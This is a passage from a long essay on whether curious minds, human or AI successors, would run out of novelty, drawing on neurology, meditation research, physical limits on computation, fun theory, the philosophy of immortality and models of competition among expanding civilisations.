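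The neurologist Dominique Laplane first described the condition in 1981. When asked what they are thinking about, these patients often answer "nothing". They can do complicated things when prompted, and they pass tests of intelligence and memory as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reports normal intellectual capacities in three patients, and Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later described eight who had lost their drive but kept their intellect. Some patients fill the time with repetition. One counted ceiling tiles and could not stop, and Laplane (2001) mentions an amateur artist who painted the same type of subject for weeks.

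These patients show almost no boredom, yet they can score normally on intelligence tests. But they are a poor model of the cheesecake eater, which pursues its goal tirelessly. Mr. M had lost the will to eat as well as the will to explore, and his wife thought he would have starved without her. The damage also impairs planning, because patients cannot picture themselves in the future, so a normal test score may overstate their abilities. A closer match would be a person who lost only curiosity and kept every other ambition.

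### Happy with what works

Robin Hanson suggested a more ordinary exception in the comments on Yudkowsky's boredom essay, which also appears on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that quite a few people are happy to keep winning by the same approach year after year, as long as it keeps bringing them money, status and sex. They may want a new car every year or a promotion every two years, but they want these as signs of status and don't expect to learn anything from them. He asked whether the boredom described in the essay was a human trait or only Yudkowsky's.

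One reply was that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since the person Hanson has in mind does not eat the same food every day or see the same film every time he goes to the cinema. Another commenter mentioned people who have played the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times. Someone answered that these players probably notice finer details than a newcomer does, or are really enjoying their friends' company, and added that he noticed something new whenever he rewatched *King Kong*. Someone else objected that if watching the same film again counts as novelty, we need another word.

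The objection is a good one, because anyone who looks closely enough can find something new in any repetition. But looking closely can also reveal repetition. In Yudkowsky's example, a conscious chess program that couldn't see its own workings would find every game different, but if it could watch itself think, it would see the same code score positions and sort moves each time. He thinks it is reasonable for a mind not to get bored with such inner routines, just as people don't get bored with breathing. Whether a life is repetitive then depends partly on which level the mind living it chooses to look at, and a successor could choose a level that no human would.

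Interest in old things also comes back. A commenter pointed out that someone who eats strawberries every six months may not enjoy them less each time. If the appetite for every dish recovered completely in six months, someone who ate one dish a day would need only about 183 dishes to avoid tiring of food. This person would get bored and insist on variety, but would never need to discover anything. A successor with this kind of boredom might cycle through a large fixed repertoire forever.

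Older people seem to explore less. In *Foraging Across the Life Span*, Mata, Wilke and Czienskowski (2013) had adults of different ages search an external environment and their own memories, and found a trend towards exploring less with age. Feynman's rule would predict this of people who explored only as a means, but older people have also already seen more. One commenter in their sixties reported tolerating boredom much less well than before and having to work a lot harder to find anything new that was good. An observer who counted only new experiences would wrongly conclude that this person was losing interest.

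People also turn down knowledge, as Schwarz's reader does when he refuses a summary of the crime novel. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's Regret*, asked nationally representative samples whether they would want to know in advance about ten events, such as a death, a divorce or the sex of an unborn child. Between 85 and 90 per cent did not want to know about the bad events, and between 40 and 70 per cent did not want to know about the good ones. Only 1 per cent wanted to know every time. Most of this knowledge was not available, so people lost nothing by refusing it, and a woman who would rather not learn the date of her husband's death may still be fascinated by black holes. But the answers do show that most people value other things besides knowing, and that peace of mind or a pleasant surprise can matter more to them.

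### Sitting still

An experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, reported in *Just Think* (2014), seems to suggest the opposite. They left people alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. The 42 people in the analysis had all felt the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid it. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

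This is striking evidence that many people find it hard to sit with nothing happening. It is much weaker evidence of curiosity, because the people who pressed the button already knew what it did. Boredom pushed them towards any stimulation at all, and the man who pressed it 190 times behaved rather like one of Olds's rats. The 24 people who didn't press the button could apparently tolerate being alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes.

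Meditators do so on purpose and for far longer, often with their attention on the breath, which is Yudkowsky's example of something too basic to get bored with. Baars (2002) describes meditation as a way of calming a constantly active mind, whereas Laplane's patients have "too much peace of mind".

Buddhism teaches that craving causes suffering, so its practice aims beyond calm to the end of craving. In one early text, a monk named Malunkyaputta threatens to leave unless the Buddha tells him whether the world is eternal and whether it is infinite. The Buddha compares him to a man shot with a poisoned arrow who won't let the surgeon pull it out until he knows the archer's name, clan and village. The Buddha leaves the questions unanswered because answers would not help to end suffering. An agent whose only goal was to end suffering would reason the same way when calculating the value of information.

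Some meditators report reaching a state in which experience stops altogether. *Cessations of Consciousness in Meditation* (Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, 2023) discusses people who say they can bring this about repeatedly, in some accounts for up to seven days. By these accounts nobody can wake them, they have no sense of time passing, and they often come out of it with a sudden feeling of clarity and openness. Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain waves of one meditator, who had practised for over 23,000 hours, during 37 cessations across 29 sessions. Alpha waves, a rhythm of about ten cycles a second, began to weaken some 40 seconds before each cessation and were weakest immediately afterwards. This suggests that something measurable accompanies the reported cessations in at least one person, but it does not confirm that experience stopped or show whether the meditator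 was more or less curious the next day.

Defenders of curiosity can fairly cite many contemplatives as examples. Meditators often say that the breath becomes more interesting the longer they watch it, and Buddhist teachers count investigation among the qualities that lead to awakening. Perhaps such people lose the restless drive for novelty but stay interested. If so, they show that a mind can do without an urge many people think it needs, but they don't show whether it could also stop valuing understanding.

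Contemplatives are also among the few people who would take a pill to end their interest in the world. For more than two thousand years, thoughtful people have given up families and careers to weaken their cravings, including the craving for new experiences. They judged the change by the values they already had, and they wanted it. An AI with a strong drive to explore might also choose to weaken that drive, even if its other values were humane.

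### From people to other minds

These exceptions do little to weaken the claim that most capable minds keep seeking novelty, since most people are still curious about something. A few clear cases would refute the stronger claim that every capable mind must do so, and Mr. M comes close to being one.

However, the fact that most people are curious is weaker evidence about advanced agents than it looks, because all humans share one evolutionary history and are closer to one case than to eight billion independent ones. The same limit applies to the exceptions. Studying drinkers who explore less than their neighbours can help us understand how human brains go wrong, but it teaches us much less about an artificial mind designed differently.

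Almost everyone described here also became capable before losing interest in novelty. Mr. M, the woman with the dial and the monks were presumably all curious as children. Their later lives are evidence about whether curiosity lasts in a mature mind, but they cannot settle whether a mind could mature without it.

Human routines also get interrupted in ways that a successor's might not. A man who wants every day to be the same still has to deal with weather, illness, new neighbours and his children's wishes, and even Olds's rat had to stop to sleep. A successor that controlled its surroundings could remove most of these interruptions. A taste for routine that makes a human life slightly dull could therefore leave very little variety if the successor controlled a galaxy.

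## Whether a finite universe would run out of things to learn

The drinkers and monks described above lost interest in novelty while the world still had plenty of it. A successor might love learning for its own sake, keep that love when it could remove it, and go on exploring after exploration stopped serving any other goal. Its future would still become repetitive if it ran out of things to learn.

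### Limits on computing

Learning takes computation, and computation takes energy. A theorem of quantum mechanics limits how many elementary operations, such as flipping one bit, a system can perform per second with a given amount of energy. A kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if it used all its mass as energy. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd (2002) applied this limit to all the matter in the observable universe since the Big Bang and got about 10¹²⁰ operations. He estimated that this matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. He put all the computing that humans had ever done at no more than about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

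The universe's accelerating expansion puts a similar limit on a successor's future computing. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal leaving Earth today can never reach anything that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can see lie within that distance. In about 150 billion years, only the 54 other galaxies in the Milky Way's own group will still be within reach.

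*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) calculates that a civilisation in an accelerating universe could process at most about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in its entire future. The civilisation would send out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light, which would turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Energy from more than halfway to the horizon could never get back, and the expansion of the universe would weaken the rest on its way. In the simplest calculation, the civilisation collects only 1/64 of the energy now inside its horizon. That energy allows only a finite amount of processing because processing a bit takes energy proportional to the temperature, and an accelerating universe has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero.

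| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Operations so far in the observable universe | about 10¹²⁰ |
| Bits that its matter could store at once | about 10⁹⁰ |
| Bits that one civilisation could process in future | at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ |
| Different strings of 400 bits | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |

### Dyson's endless thought

The physicist Freeman Dyson hoped there was no such limit. In *Time Without End* (1979), written before anyone had discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, he argued that a civilisation could think for ever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that living things could run at any temperature, with all their processes slowing in proportion as they cooled. A creature at half the temperature would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

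Cooling alone is not enough, because a very cold body gets rid of waste heat too slowly. Dyson proposed that a civilisation hibernate for longer and longer periods and keep radiating heat while asleep. In his example, both the temperature and the share of time spent awake fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thought then falls as t^(−3/4), and the rate of energy use as t^(−9/8). Over all future time, a rate that falls as t^(−p) adds up to a finite total only if p is more than 1, so the number of thoughts grows without limit while the energy used stays finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need no more energy in total than the sun gives off in a few hours, but having ten times as many thoughts would take 10,000 times as long.

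Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, replied that the scheme fails in an accelerating universe. The temperature there has a minimum, so the energy needed per thought stops falling, and a finite store of energy allows only finitely many thoughts. They argued that hibernation fails in any expanding universe because every alarm clock made from a finite number of particles eventually breaks, and nobody would be awake to repair it. A computer that never erased anything could in principle run on almost no energy, but a civilisation with a finite memory has to erase old records to take in anything new. Krauss and Starkman added that finite information allows only finitely many distinct computations.

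For an agent that loves novelty, that last point means endless time would not guarantee endless novelty. In practice the agent would run out of energy long before it ran out of different states to be in. A 400-bit memory has more possible states than the number of bits one civilisation could process in its whole future. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson later defended the core of his argument by replacing digital computers with analogue ones, but his original scenario still does not work if the acceleration continues.

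The acceleration, which astronomers attribute to *dark energy*, may not continue. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) describes the evidence that dark energy changes over time as not negligible, though its strength depends on the data and methods used. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fitted one particular model to such data and found a 93.8 per cent preference for a future change that might eventually make the universe collapse. Dyson had calculated that the kind of life he considered could have only a finite amount of thought in a collapsing universe. A universe that expanded without accelerating would be more promising, but Krauss and Starkman argued that a civilisation there could still collect only a finite amount of energy. They allowed for exotic ways around this limit, such as creating new universes, but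 called them vastly more speculative.

### More patterns than anyone could try

A finite amount of computing doesn't imply a shortage of new things. Fifty characters of plain text take 400 bits, and there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, different 400-bit strings. If every operation in Lloyd's estimate had written a different one, most would still be unwritten. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* cites a looser limit of about 10¹²² bits on what any one experiment could ever use, but there are more 406-bit strings than that.

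An agent that wanted only to see things it hadn't seen before could therefore toss a coin 400 times, read the result and start again. A repeat would become likely only after about 10⁶⁰ rounds. Few people would call this discovery, because nearly all the strings are noise. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings.

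The agent wouldn't run out of structured strings either, but it may run out of things to learn from them. Suppose it writes each 400-bit string twice in a row. This gives 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ strings of 800 bits, all with the same obvious pattern. As with the compressing agent's lamps, it would learn the pattern from the first few.

Even when an agent learns something from every new case, it usually learns less from each than from the one before. Suppose it wants to know how often a biased coin lands heads. After n tosses, it has learned roughly ½ log₂ n bits about the bias, so it would learn about 200 bits from 10¹²⁰ tosses, half of them from the first 10⁶⁰.

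### Laws, mathematics and designs

Whether an agent runs out therefore depends on what it wants to learn. It is most likely to run out of laws of nature. If a few pages can state them all, a superintelligence might learn them in its first thousand years and never have that pleasure again. It could still measure things, but it would only be filling in details that the laws already covered. Nobody has shown that there is a final theory, and there may be deeper laws beneath any that physicists find. However, the remaining discoveries might take enormous resources. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's book on utopia describes a possible future in which any further discovery needs a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an AI with a brain the size of Jupiter.

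Dyson hoped that physics was inexhaustible, with "new worlds to explore" however far into the future life went. But according to *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed our event horizon, so we will never see them as they are today. Krauss and Starkman calculated that in a little more than two trillion years, the expansion will have stretched light from everything outside our local supercluster too far for us to detect. An agent that wanted to know about distant galaxies should study them early, because it would have less to look at each year.

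Mathematics is different, because Gödel proved that if a list of axioms is consistent, could be written out by a computer, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it cannot settle every question about whole numbers. Dyson based his hope for physics on an analogy with this theorem, but the theorem is about axioms, and physics might still have a complete set of laws.

The *Busy Beaver* function shows more concretely how mathematics goes on. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer with a fixed number of internal states. BB(N) is the largest number of steps that any machine with N states that eventually stops can run, starting from a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Mathematicians proved in 2024 that the fifth is 47,176,870, and the sixth is more than 10²⁸⁷⁹. No computer program can calculate every value, because such a program could be used to tell whether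 any given machine would ever stop, and Turing proved that no program can do that.

A finite agent would run out of energy before it exhausted mathematics. It couldn't watch the six-state busy beaver champion finish, because the universe doesn't allow the 10²⁸⁷⁹ operations required, so it would have to learn about the machine through a clever proof. But an infinite supply of truths doesn't guarantee an infinite supply of interesting ones. Multiplication alone has infinitely many true results, and few people would want to learn them all.

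Designs for things worth having, such as operas, cities or whole lives, fall somewhere between laws and mathematics. If their size is limited, so is their number, but it can still be enormous. Suppose a design takes 1,000 bits to specify and only one in 10¹⁰⁰ is any good. There would still be about 10²⁰¹ good designs, far more than anyone could build. An agent that searched blindly would find only about 10²⁰ of them in 10¹²⁰ attempts. To find more, it would need to understand what makes a design good, but that understanding might also make each new design less surprising. How soon the agent ran out would depend on how different a design had to be from earlier ones to count as new.

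### The 162,329th table leg

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer lives as software. He has mastered mathematics, written over three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. Now he has altered himself to be fascinated by carving table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. In the essay *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky calls the passage horrifying and asks whether a mind with unlimited time would really end up like Peer.

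He takes the worry seriously because a mind can learn each lesson only once. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a sequence of moves can act as a tool, or that some positions are impossible to reach. They can't learn those lessons again from a second scramble, and they would probably learn nothing as basic even from a four-dimensional version. Cleverer minds also learn faster, so it seems they would run out sooner.

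Yudkowsky answers that cleverer minds can also learn things that simpler ones can't. A chimpanzee could amuse itself for years with tasks that would bore a human in an hour, but it will never understand Rubik's Cube. A mind can enjoy problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for it, and as it improves, problems it once couldn't attempt become merely very hard. The number of problems a mind of size N could represent grows as 2ᴺ. He suggests that even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as N², there would be "way more fun than you can handle".

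A mind in a finite universe can't grow for ever, so it matters a great deal how fast the number of enjoyable problems grows with the mind's size in bits, N. Suppose, very roughly, that one mind used all of Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ bits and could perform 10¹²⁰ operations. If the number of problems grew as N², there would be 10¹⁸⁰ of them, and the mind could never finish. If the number grew only in proportion to N, there would be 10⁹⁰ problems and 10³⁰ operations for each, about a twentieth of Lloyd's upper estimate for all human computing, and the mind might well finish. Yudkowsky gives no evidence for either rate, and he describes his argument as a reason for hope, not a proof. He thinks the Busy Beaver function suggests an endless sequence of deep insights, but admits that few people would want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines.

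One of his readers also argued that if minds could copy insights directly to one another, only an insight that was new to everybody would count, and the universe might not contain enough natural problems for everyone. This would be a serious problem for a civilisation of AIs, since they could share what they learned immediately. If a million discoveries remained, ten minds could make 100,000 each, but among 10¹⁵ minds at most one in a billion would ever make one. Another reader argued that carving table legs could still teach the carver something, because the 89,402nd leg might have something crawling in it that upset the carver's whole theory of table legs.

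### Tedium at the end of progress

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what people would do if the arrival of superintelligence went well. Machines would do all useful work, and at technological maturity people could alter human nature however they liked, so anyone could remove the feeling of boredom. Bostrom therefore asks whether lives would still be objectively interesting, however they felt to the people living them. Bayesian Investor's *deep utopia* (2024) notes that Bostrom spends many pages on whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. Bostrom thinks that objective interestingness will probably peak around the time superintelligence arrives, because the great discoveries will then be in the past.

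Not everything good in life depends on discovery, however. Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage that says Shakespeare might stop being interesting after a few decades of study, but the enjoyment of a cup of tea renews itself. The passage suggests that the 162,330th cup, on a two-hundredth birthday, may be worth as much as an earlier one.

The philosopher Bernard Williams had made a darker argument in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken a potion that has kept her 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, and finally refuses another dose and dies. Williams did not think this outcome was peculiar to her. He argued that people go on living because of *categorical desires*, such as the wish to finish a book or raise a child, which give them a reason to be alive in the first place. Someone whose character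 stayed the same would eventually satisfy or lose all such desires, because only so many things can happen that mean anything to one particular person. Someone whose character kept changing might avoid boredom, but she would have little reason now to look forward to the life of the very different person she would become.

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams had overlooked a large class of pleasures. Some pleasures are *self-exhausting*, such as climbing a mountain once to prove that you can. Others are *repeatable*, including good food, music, sex and prayer. People can enjoy them indefinitely if they leave enough time between them and mix them with other things. An immortal life could include occasional boredom, as mortal lives do, and still be worth continuing.

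Fischer has a good reply to the claim that an immortal life must become unbearable, but his reply gives little support to the claim that a successor's future would be full of discovery. Like the person with 183 dishes, a being that lived on repeatable pleasures might never need a new one. Williams's dilemma also seems weaker for an AI than for Elina Makropulos. An AI could keep its love of learning fixed while its memory and abilities grew, so it could take on problems that once meant nothing to it and still recognise itself. It would face Williams's dilemma only when it could grow no further.

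### What an agent might do as the supply ran low

An agent that saw novelty running out could try to make it last. A million remaining discoveries would last about 2,700 years at one a day, or 100 million years at one a century. Rationing wouldn't add to the total, and an agent that slept between discoveries wouldn't notice the difference. But an agent that saved its energy until the universe was colder could do far more thinking, because erasing a bit at today's background temperature takes about 10³⁰ times as much energy as it would at the universe's minimum temperature. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) proposes that advanced civilisations may already be sleeping for this reason. While they waited, the universe's expansion would carry most matter away. The same paper estimates that a civilisation that gathered the matter within its reach would have between 8 and 35 per cent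 of it left, after using the rest to move it.

An agent that wanted the experience of finding things out could avoid running out of discoveries by forgetting old ones. It could erase its proof of Pythagoras's theorem and discover it again, like a reader who enjoys a detective novel twice because he has forgotten who did it. An agent that wanted to understand the world would keep the proof, because forgetting it would leave the agent understanding less. Any agent with a finite memory might still have to forget some things to make room for others. Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile if it meant erasing all trace of one's origins.

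Changing its tastes, as Peer does, would suit an agent that cared about its own enjoyment, but an agent that cared only about learning would refuse, as the cube-maker refused happiness. Peer leaves the choice to software that gives him a new vocation at random intervals. One reader thought Peer hadn't run out of hard problems, and that the software just happened to pick an easy task after several difficult ones. If so, Peer is an example of how an agent free to change its tastes might stop learning long before it ran out of things to learn.

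The agent could also invent puzzles. In an earlier essay on *fun theory*, Yudkowsky looked for a single kind of fun that would never run out, and proposed solving new, complex problems that break down into smaller problems, which break down in turn. A reader of *Complex Novelty* couldn't see why solving another arbitrary mathematical problem would be better than carving another table leg. It would be better if solving the problem taught the agent a method for harder ones, as solving a first Rubik's Cube does. An agent could keep scrambling the same Cube forever with almost no effort, but to keep learning it would have to invent new kinds of puzzle, and those might become harder to find too.

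## Competition among many expanding AIs

If several AIs, or several civilisations of them, expanded at the same time, a successor that loved learning might have to compete with others that did not. Any resources it used to satisfy its curiosity would be unavailable for growth, so the others might overtake it. Some writers expect competition to favour curiosity instead, because rivals keep setting each other new problems that only a learning mind can solve.

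### Rivals as a source of problems

Yudkowsky's paperclip maker can settle on one method because nobody is trying to take its factories. Phil Goetz, a LessWrong contributor, objected in a comment on *Value is Fragile*. He agreed that a mind without competitors might lose its boredom, but he thought Yudkowsky had raised and never answered a different question, whether minds without boredom would fail to thrive. Goetz inferred that Yudkowsky was picturing an AI that became powerful so quickly that it had no competitors left.

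He himself argued that intelligent minds that transform their surroundings already exist, and that their competition keeps those surroundings changing quickly. In a quickly changing world, only minds that constantly learn can stay powerful, and he thought such minds would need boredom. He concluded that we could stop worrying about a world dominated by paperclip makers, provided that competition continued.

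Goetz compared animals that mind boredom with animals that don't, and also claimed that no line of animals loses intelligence once it has evolved. He concluded that people should study the conditions that produced intelligence, consciousness, curiosity and affection, and try to keep the future within those conditions, rather than list human values and write them into an AI. He thought minds that had won a competition among many AIs would be much more likely to have values humans could tolerate than minds built from such a list.

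The ratchet is doubtful, because selection can also remove what an organism no longer needs. The sea squirt evolved to digest part of its own brain once it has found a rock. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) gives a starker example, Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA kept in a laboratory with everything it needed to be copied. It grew shorter and shorter because shorter strands copied faster and outcompeted the original. Sotala fears that technology will do something similar to people by removing the constraints that once made their traits necessary, so that anyone who refused to shed the unnecessary ones would be outcompeted by someone who did.

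Goetz's conclusion about paperclip makers also goes further than his argument. If one AI wants paperclips, another wants knowledge, and they are at war, both will study weapons, codes and each other, because the loser gets nothing it wants. Competition can eliminate a paperclip maker that refuses to learn, but it doesn't select against one that learns in order to make paperclips later.

Rivals may not supply new problems forever, either. A rock, paper, scissors player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, without learning anything about them. If conflict between mature AIs had a solution of this kind, each might find it once and follow it from then on. But real conflict may be far too complicated to solve, and then each side would keep gaining by finding moves the other had not considered.

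Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis. He argues that the drives Omohundro lists, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are the only final values that matter, because every final value in nature arose by exaggerating something useful as a means. He considers the drive to improve one's own intelligence the greatest of these, and he expects an AI devoted to it to outcompete any AI held back by other goals.

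In a simple model, competition favours thinking only up to the point where more of it would slow growth. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between thinking and building, and its growth rate is proportional to the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. An AI that wanted only to grow would split them evenly, which gives √(50 × 50) = 50. An AI that loves thinking and gives it 80 units gets √(80 × 20) = 40, so it grows 20 per cent more slowly and would lose to the first.

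Land also imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Land argues that refusing it means trusting something above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and that nobody can keep that up for long. One critic replied that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to preserve his values. This is a good answer if Gandhi has plenty of time, but he might have to decide quickly if his enemies had already taken the pill, so Land's argument is strongest when rivals are close.

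### What useless questions cost

Consider two lineages of AIs that both grow exponentially. One gives up 1 per cent of its growth rate to investigate things that will never be useful to it. By the time its rival has doubled 1,000 times, the curious lineage has doubled 990 times, so it is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times smaller. The table shows how many times larger the rival becomes:

| Growth rate given up | After the rival's 100th doubling | After its 170th | After its 1,000th |
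|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.007 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| 1% | 2 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 130,000 | 10³⁰ |

No lineage could double its mass 1,000 times, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach holds about as much matter as 100 billion suns, an AI that started with a single kilogram would control all of that matter after about 170 doublings. Its growth couldn't stay exponential for that long, since nothing can spread faster than light. So if curiosity reduced a lineage's growth rate by 1 per cent, the lineage would end up, at worst, about a third of its rival's size.

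Competition can continue after growth stops. Suppose a fixed number of computers run copies of two kinds of mind, and in each generation the curious kind leaves 1 per cent fewer copies than the other. If the two start out equally common, the curious kind will be a thousand times rarer than the other after about 690 generations. If each generation lasted a day, that would take less than two years.

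Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which competition removes the activities people now pursue for their own sake, even though intelligent and complex organisation survives. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, sketches how this could happen to digital minds, which would be easy to copy and modify. The minds that spread might have better concentration, more commitment to work, and either more joy in it or more fear of doing it badly. They might lose whatever did not help them, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they would no longer be conscious.

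Assadi also explains why a small cost may matter more in the future than it does today. People now earn far more than they need to survive, but income per person can't grow forever if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. Population growth might then push incomes down to subsistence. Suppose a digital mind earns 100 units of computing and needs 99 to do its job, so it can spend one on astronomy. If anyone can copy it, copying will be profitable until competition for jobs reduces its pay to 99. A mind that insists on astronomy then can't cover its running costs.

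However, a love of learning might not put a mind at a competitive disadvantage. An AI that designed engines could value understanding them for its own sake and do the same work as a colleague who cared only about the pay. If it tended to underrate the benefits of investigating, this love might even improve its work, much as a taste for looking helped the animals in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. The AI is at a disadvantage only when it wants to know something that doesn't help it compete, such as who carved a particular statue. Selection could therefore leave a galaxy full of minds that are curious only about useful things.

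Questions that seem useless sometimes turn out to be useful. Suppose the curious lineage spends 1 per cent of its growth on them and finds something that makes everything grow 2 per cent faster. It then grows about 1 per cent faster than a rival that never looked. But if the rival can copy the discovery without spending any of its own growth, it gets the full 2 per cent and is ahead again. Lucky curiosity therefore gives a competitive advantage only when the discoverer can keep the secret or sell it. A rival could also explore odd questions as a policy, like the agent that dug up a thousand patches of ground.

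### A race for empty space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how competition would affect colonists spreading between the stars. Small craft called seeds land at a star, grow a colony, and send out more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the star. Colonies differ in their values and act on them freely, while technology stays the same. Hanson thought fixed technology plausible once civilisations knew the laws of physics well and had explored a very wide range of designs.

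If this goes on for long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. Hanson proves this by supposing that a frontier colony could keep up and also increase its numbers. Some of its descendants could then give up that increase to travel a little faster, and they would overtake the old frontier. The process stops only when, on average, exactly one of the seeds launched from a star survives to settle another.

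Colonies at such a frontier have no resources to spare. If each colony in a lineage spent 1 per cent of its seeds' budget on studying statues, it could expect only 0.99 successful seeds, and the expected number of descendants after 1,000 generations would be about 1/23,000. The lineage could avoid this loss only by travelling more slowly. Colonists at the frontier need not dislike knowledge. They spend nothing on it because the lineages that did have fallen behind.

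Hanson's proposed explanation for why the sky looks empty is bleak for anyone who hopes for an interesting universe. He compares colonists' expansion through space to a fire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up and do not stay to build lasting civilisations. Starlight, gas clouds and other resources that take a long time to exploit remain unused.

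Hanson's model leaves room for some learning. Far from where the expansion began, his colonists are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the frontier, and he suggests that this may matter for future models that include research. They would develop a better engine, however long it took, if the results reached the frontier in time. Hanson also says that a slower wave of colonists with quite different preferences could follow the first and use the resources it left. A wave travelling at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. He does not work out what these colonists would be like, and admits that this is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

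In a 1998 mailing list discussion of the paper, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders of each region. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see.

In Hanson's calculation, volume depends on the cube of speed, and a small loss of speed looks harmless. If two civilisations expand in all directions and never meet, the one that is 1 per cent slower encloses about 3 per cent less volume, because 0.99³ is about 0.97. The same 1 per cent could have a much larger effect in the earlier examples, where a lineage that grew exponentially could end up about a third of its rival's size, and minds that competed for a fixed number of computers became a thousand times rarer.

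But the slower civilisation loses every star that both could reach, unless it gets there first. Suppose the two start at the same moment from stars 10 light years apart, and the faster one's probes can fly past stars that the slower one has taken. In the direction directly away from its rival, the slower one has a head start of 10 light years. At a 1 per cent disadvantage, it loses that lead after about 990 light years. Its territory ends up as a sphere about 1,000 light years across, a small part of one galaxy, while its rival takes everything outside. In general, the head start lasts for roughly the distance between the two starting points divided by the fraction of speed lost:

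| Speed lost | Volume lost if the two never meet | Farthest the slower one gets if they start 10 light years apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 990 light years |
| One part in a million | 0.0003% | 10 million light years |
| One part in a trillion | three parts in a trillion | 10 trillion light years |

The distance in the last row is hundreds of times greater than any probe from Earth could ever travel, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond 16.5 billion light years out of reach. A civilisation that lost only a trillionth of its speed would therefore get almost exactly half of the galaxies it was competing for. The outcome depends on whether curiosity slows a civilisation by a hundredth or by something nearer to a trillionth.

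### Waiting until the race is over

Carl Shulman argued for the smaller figure on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined two neighbouring civilisations. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand as single-mindedly as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then use their resources for what they value.

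The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. A probe needs a sophisticated AI and an enormous store of technical knowledge anyway, so Shulman supposed that the instructions would add perhaps a billionth to the data on board. Since the data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and chance events such as collisions would matter far more.

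They would not have to burn everything along the way, as Hanson's colonists do. Destroying a solar system to speed up a few probes makes sense while there are many galaxies left to claim, but there is no reason to do it for the last few. Shulman also expected far less mutation than in living things, because computers can keep several copies of their instructions, compare them and correct errors.

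Hanson agreed in the comments that a civilisation could gain a large share of the unburned resources in this way, if it controlled a large share of the frontier at the start and waited until a star was too far behind the frontier to matter. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

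His argument works as well for curiosity as for happiness. A successor that valued discoveries could study only engines on the way and leave the statues until later. But it would have to care about discoveries in the far future almost as much as immediate ones. If each year's discoveries counted for a billionth less than the previous year's, those made after 10 billion years would count for only about 1/22,000 as much as today's, and the successor would not wait. An AI with a mere urge to investigate, rather than a settled wish for knowledge, might also be unable to wait unless it could switch the urge off.

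Distant galaxies will pass out of sight while the probes are travelling, so an agent that wanted to know about them would have to look now and accept some delay in expanding. It could shorten the delay by leaving observers at home to send their findings after the probes. One reader of Shulman's post expected colonists behind the frontier to do research anyway, and to beam the results and spare energy forward with lasers. That research would be useful, but a telescope built for navigation could also record much that was not.

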